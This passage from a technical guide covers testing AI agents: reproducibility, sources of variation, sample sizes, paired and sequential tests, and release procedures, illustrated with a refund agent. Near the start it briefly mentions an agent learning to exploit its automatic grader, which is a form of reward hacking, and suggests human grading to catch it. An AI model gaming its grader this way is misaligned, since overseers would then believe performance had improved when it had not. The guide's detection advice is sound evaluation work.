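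Similar tasks should all go in either the training set or the test set. If the agent trains on a task about a cracked kettle and is tested on one about a cracked toaster, it may pass by copying the earlier run. A harder test would use policies and tools that don't appear in training, as Gupta and colleagues did with their 11 new servers.

It also helps to test the agent with a grader that was not used in training. Gupta and colleagues used one model to assign rewards during training and another to grade the test, and some of the agents that earned lower rewards did better on the test tasks. For the refund agent, a person could read and grade a sample of complete runs after each round of training. If the automatic score rises while the person's grades stay the same, the agent has probably learned to exploit the automatic grader.

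Finally, the developer should rerun the tasks that the old agent passed, with enough repetitions to tell a real drop in performance from chance. A repair may leave the kettle refund working but cause the agent to break the rule about the $140 coffee machine.

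## Getting reproducible results and telling a real change from noise

Suppose the refund agent succeeded in 90 of 100 runs before its repairs and in 84 of 100 afterwards. The repairs may have broken something, or the drop may be chance. An agent with a steady success rate of 87% would have at least six fewer successes in the second of two such batches about one time in eight. To tell which it is, the tester has to keep everything except the repairs as constant as possible, and then make enough runs to distinguish a real change from the remaining variation.

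### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What can change between runs | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model's random choice among likely tokens | A fixed seed where the server supports one, otherwise more runs |
| Numerical effects | The last digits of the model's calculations | Special server software, otherwise more runs |
| Model updates and retirements | The model behind a name | An exact version identifier, or a private copy of an open model |
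| Simulated customers | What the customer says and remembers | The same user model and prompt for both versions, and more runs |
| Live websites and tools | Content, layout and availability | Local copies with fixed versions and data, or recorded replies |
| Machines and time limits | Memory, speed and network delays | The same machines and limits for both versions |

Numerical effects arise because a computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes requests from several people in one batch, and the other requests can affect the calculation for yours. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, makes the sampling repeatable but doesn't remove this effect. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect is significant for tokens with a probability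 between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1. An agent is therefore most likely to change course at points where more than one next token was plausible.

Server software can make the result independent of the batch, but this slows processing. *CoRun* (2026) measured up to 74% lower throughput, and in *LLM-42* (2026) a single request that needed this mode slowed a batch of eleven by 56%. Caches, which let a server reuse earlier work on the start of a prompt, are another cause of different answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

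A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes *version drift*, in which the provider serves the same model with different infrastructure, filters or default settings, from *product drift*, in which the provider replaces or withdraws the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 model services for more than four months, recorded the probabilities of a single token, and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. Of these changes, 34 affected models with public weights, so choosing an open model protects testers only if they run it themselves. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after such a change, published test results may describe a model that users no longer get.

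A single changed result is poor evidence of such an update. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper takes this as a sign of a silent change, but ordinary sampling could also have caused the failure. Tracking token probabilities, as in the hourly study, is a more sensitive check and costs very little.

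The best way to keep websites and tools the same between test runs is to use private copies. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs 23 real business applications in containers with fixed versions, settings and data, and restores the starting state before every task.

Machine resources can affect an agent's score as much as the choice of model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Compared with strictly enforcing the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power, removing the limits raised the success rate by six percentage points and cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 0.5%. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes, and scores stayed within the noise. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks in ways that tighter limits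 had prevented, such as installing large software packages.

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each run a set amount of memory and stopping it only if it reaches a higher limit. The gap between the two should be large enough to absorb brief peaks in memory use but small enough not to change the score. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model's servers are slower when busy, though they did not measure this. A tester who runs the old version in the morning and the new one in the evening could mistake the effect of server traffic for a regression.

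### What "reproducible" can mean

| Aim | What has to stay the same | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one run exactly | Model, seed, numerical results and every tool reply | Finding a bug |
| Repeat a result statistically | The agent, the tasks and the test conditions | Checking a success rate |
| Reach the same conclusion in a new setup | Only the question | Deciding whether a finding applies elsewhere |

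Testers can often repeat a run exactly without calling the model again. If they saved the model's replies, they can feed them back to the harness to reproduce the same bug.

A statistical repeat should produce a similar success rate, even though the trajectories differ. If the refund agent succeeds in 85 of 100 runs one week and 80 of 100 the next, the results are compatible, because the standard error of the difference (its typical size when nothing has changed) is more than five points.

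Reaching the same conclusion in a new setup is a harder test, but a conclusion can hold even when the scores change. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed the agents' order (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order). The repairs would have overturned few claims about which agent is better, but they might have overturned claims about how many tasks an agent can solve.

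### What 60,000 trajectories show

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026) reports the largest direct measurement of run-to-run variation. It tested 12 configurations: three models in two harnesses, each at the model's usual temperature and at temperature zero. Each configuration ran ten times on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the table, the figure after ± is the standard deviation across these ten runs, in percentage points.

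| Model | Harness | Usual temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

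The best and worst of the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This range overstates the uncertainty in a single round, since the extremes of ten measurements usually lie about three standard deviations apart. Even so, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single rounds of the same agent would differ by two points or more about a third of the time. A two-point improvement based on one round of each agent is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

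Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairs. It may have increased the variation, but ten rounds are too few to be sure. It also made DeepSWE-preview perform much worse. If testers set the temperature to zero but leave it higher in production, they are testing a different agent from the one they deploy.

The runs began to differ early. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the usual temperature and 56 at temperature zero. Two Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero had the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

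The best configuration of these models solved 64% of the tasks, while Anthropic puts today's leading models above 80% on the same benchmark. An agent that solves nearly every task should have steadier scores, but leading agents' scores are also closer together, so smaller variation can still hide the differences between them. The study covers only coding, and neither harness condensed its history, though condensing may add variation.

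### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the shop wants to notice if the refund agent's success rate falls from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 90%, and wants a 90% chance of noticing a fall to 80%. That 90% chance is the test's *power*. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 1.282.

If 90% is a fixed standard, the shop has to measure only the new version:

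n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1]² ≈ 100 runs.

If 90% is itself an estimate from the old version, both rates are uncertain, and each version needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214 runs.

That is 428 runs in total. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, for example, takes about 745 runs per version. Wiedmann and colleagues could use only five runs per configuration because they averaged each option over more than a hundred configurations.

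For 80% power, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends running its benchmark for nine rounds per agent to detect a two-point difference and 36 rounds to detect a one-point difference. Each round contains 500 runs, so nine rounds take 4,500 runs. A similar benchmark with only 50 tasks would need nearly 90 rounds to detect a two-point difference, because each round would be noisier.

#### More runs or more tasks?

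The calculation above assumes independent runs. It works for 214 runs of the kettle task if the shop only wants to know about that task, but not for 21 runs each of ten tasks if the shop wants to know about customer requests in general, because another kind of request may be much harder than those ten.

If the tasks are a random sample of requests, the variance of the average success rate is

B/T + W/(T × m),

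where T is the number of tasks, m is the number of runs per task, B is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half of all requests and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. Then B is 0.04 and W is 0.12.

| Test | Runs | Standard error for all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 20 runs each | 200 | 6.8 points |
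| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 10 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 6.3 points |

Repetition can't make up for a small set of tasks, but it is still the right choice for a regression test, which checks whether the agent can do these particular tasks as well as before. For that purpose, the standard error of the first test is only 2.4 points.

#### Comparing the versions task by task

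A tester can get more information from the same number of runs by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the reason. For n tasks with scores x for one version and y for the other, the variance of the average difference is

(s²ₓ + s²ᵧ − 2 Cov(x, y)) / n.

Hard tasks tend to be hard for both versions, so the covariance is positive and the variance shrinks. Here is an invented example with 200 tasks and one run per version:

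| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 166 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 16 |

The old version passed 90% of the tasks and the new one 85%. Based on these percentages alone, a drop at least this large would occur about 6.5% of the time if the versions were equally good. McNemar's test uses only the 18 tasks on which the versions differed, and the new version failed 14 of them. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to fail any one of these tasks, and the new version would fail 14 or more only 1.5% of the time.

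Pairing is valid only if both versions get the same task. Jarmak had to abandon it in one experiment because one agent received an altered copy of the code under the same task name. Paired comparisons also need repeated runs. In another of Jarmak's tests, one configuration led by 0.054 on a group of five tasks, and the whole lead came from a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task had disappeared.

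### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

If the new version fails the first eight of 100 planned runs, there is little point in doing the other 92. But a tester can't repeat an ordinary significance test after every few runs and stop when it shows a drop in performance, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test*, which accounts for the repeated checks.

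With the same numbers as before, the tester keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- After a failure, add ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693, because a failure is twice as likely at 80% success as at 90%.
- After a success, add ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118.
- Stop and fail the version if the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89.
- Stop and pass it if the score reaches ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

Twenty straight successes or five straight failures therefore end the test. One failure cancels out nearly six successes:

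| Failures so far | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 3 | 37 |

Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for the test if the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for the fixed test. If the rate is near 85%, the average is about 80, and some tests go on much longer, so the tester needs to set a maximum number of runs.

A pass means that the results fit a success rate of 90% much better than one of 80%, but it doesn't prove that the rate is 90%. The tester should also put the tasks in random order, since a test that starts with 20 easy ones would end before it reached a hard one. When the aim is to estimate the success rate rather than to make a decision, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) suggests using Bayesian statistics to judge when the estimate is precise enough to stop.

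### AgentAssay and its savings

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, builds these methods into a tool for regression testing. Its most useful idea is a third verdict. The tool calculates a 95% confidence interval for the success rate and compares it with a required minimum. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets the verdict "inconclusive". With a minimum of 85%, the same observed rate of 90% can lead to different verdicts:

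| Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

An ordinary test would have to call the first result a pass or a fail, although 50 runs can't settle the question.

The rule for comparing two versions is less sound. It rejects the new version only if the fall is statistically significant and the *measured* fall is at least as large as the smallest one that matters, say ten points. But if the true fall is exactly ten points, the measured fall will be smaller than that about half the time, so the rule would reject the new version in only about half of such cases. The paper claims at least 90%. A worked example also contains two wrong numbers. By the paper's formulas, the fixed test needs about 190 runs instead of 109, and when the agent has got worse, the sequential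 test needs about 54 instead of 34.

The paper reports savings of 78% to 100%, from experiments with five models and 7,605 runs. The 78% comes from the sequential test, which stopped after 22 runs on average instead of 100. But every agent in this comparison succeeded every time, and a sequential test always stops early on a perfect record, as the one above does after 20 successes. The success rate never fell, so the experiment can't show how many runs the tool needs to detect a drop.

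Bhardwaj also reports that a "behavioral fingerprint" detected changes 86% of the time where pass-or-fail tests detected none. The fingerprint is a list of numbers describing each run, such as its length and its mix of tools. The experiment did not introduce known faults, so nobody can tell which detections were false alarms. Tests with deliberate regressions were still in preparation. The runs were also short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model.

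The claimed saving of 100% comes from using stored trajectories and making no new runs. A tester can regrade stored trajectories of the old version with a corrected grader, search them for broken rules, or use them as the baseline in a comparison. Using them as the baseline halves the number of new runs if the model and the environment haven't changed.

Stored trajectories can't show how a changed agent behaves. If the new version reads the policy before it looks up the order, the stored trajectory doesn't record the result of that choice, and its later steps come from a run the new version would not have made. Bhardwaj acknowledges this in a theorem stating that detecting a regression generally requires runs of the new version. The 100% figure therefore applies to checks of past behavior, not to the decision whether to release a change.

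### A release procedure

Anthropic recommends keeping two sets of tasks. A *capability* set contains tasks the agent still finds hard, and developers use it to measure progress. A *regression* set contains tasks the agent should pass nearly every time. When the agent masters a capability task, the task can move to the regression set. For the refund agent, a release could then go like this:

1. Write down the smallest fall that matters, the error rates, the maximum number of runs and the rules for excluding a run. Do this before seeing any results.
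2. Run the component tests and the reference solutions, and repair any failures before starting expensive runs.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same tasks during the same period, in random order and on the same machines. An old score from the spring won't do, because the model may have changed since then.
4. Compare the results task by task. Read the trajectories of tasks that only the old version passed.
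5. Release the version if it passes and block it if it fails. If the result is inconclusive, make more runs or have a person decide.
6. Block the release after any confirmed severe violation, such as a payment to the wrong customer, whatever the average.
7. Repeat the regression set on a schedule after the release, and add a task for every new kind of failure that customers report.

The maximum number of runs in step 1 can't be too low. Bhardwaj recommends 30 runs per task for detecting falls of at least 15 points, but the sequential test above is designed to detect a ten-point fall. With that test, an agent with a true success rate of 90% would pass within 30 runs only about 27% of the time, so a person would have to review most of its releases.

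Testing many tasks separately makes a false alarm more likely. If 50 tasks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, a version with no regressions has a 92% chance of failing at least one. The Holm–Bonferroni correction deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. To count as a regression, the smallest must be at most 0.05/50 = 0.001, the next at most 0.05/49, and so on until one exceeds its limit.

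Changes to the test need rules too. Terminal-Bench now uses its version number to show which old results are still valid. If the first number changes, for example because a task or its time limit changed, testers must run the agents again. If the second changes, only the grader is different, so testers can regrade the old trajectories. If only the third changes, for an edit such as a documentation correction, the old results remain valid.

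### What to publish

Many published results lack the details that another team would need. Li and Storhaug (2026), in *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering*, examined 18 recent conference papers on software agents. All of them named their models, but only a few gave the exact version. Only one compared its agent with an existing agent. A complete report would include:

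| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Versions | Exact identifiers and settings of the agent's model, the simulated user and any model used as a grader, with the dates of the runs |
| Prompts | The full instructions, tool descriptions and grading rubrics |
| Harness | The code version, turn limits, retry rules and method of condensing the history |
| Environment | The version of the tasks, the starting data, guaranteed and maximum resources, and time limits |
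| Runs | The number of tasks and of runs per task, the result of every run, and the method used to calculate the uncertainty |
| Exclusions | Every run left out, the reason, and whether the rule existed before the test |
| Cost | Tokens, money and time, including failed runs and retries |
| Trajectories | The complete records, with customers' personal data removed |

The results of individual runs are more useful than the average, because other researchers can use them to make paired comparisons or calculate different measures. Complete trajectories can be very large, so Li and Storhaug suggest publishing summaries where necessary. Because a summary written by a language model may be biased, the report should also include the prompt used to produce it.
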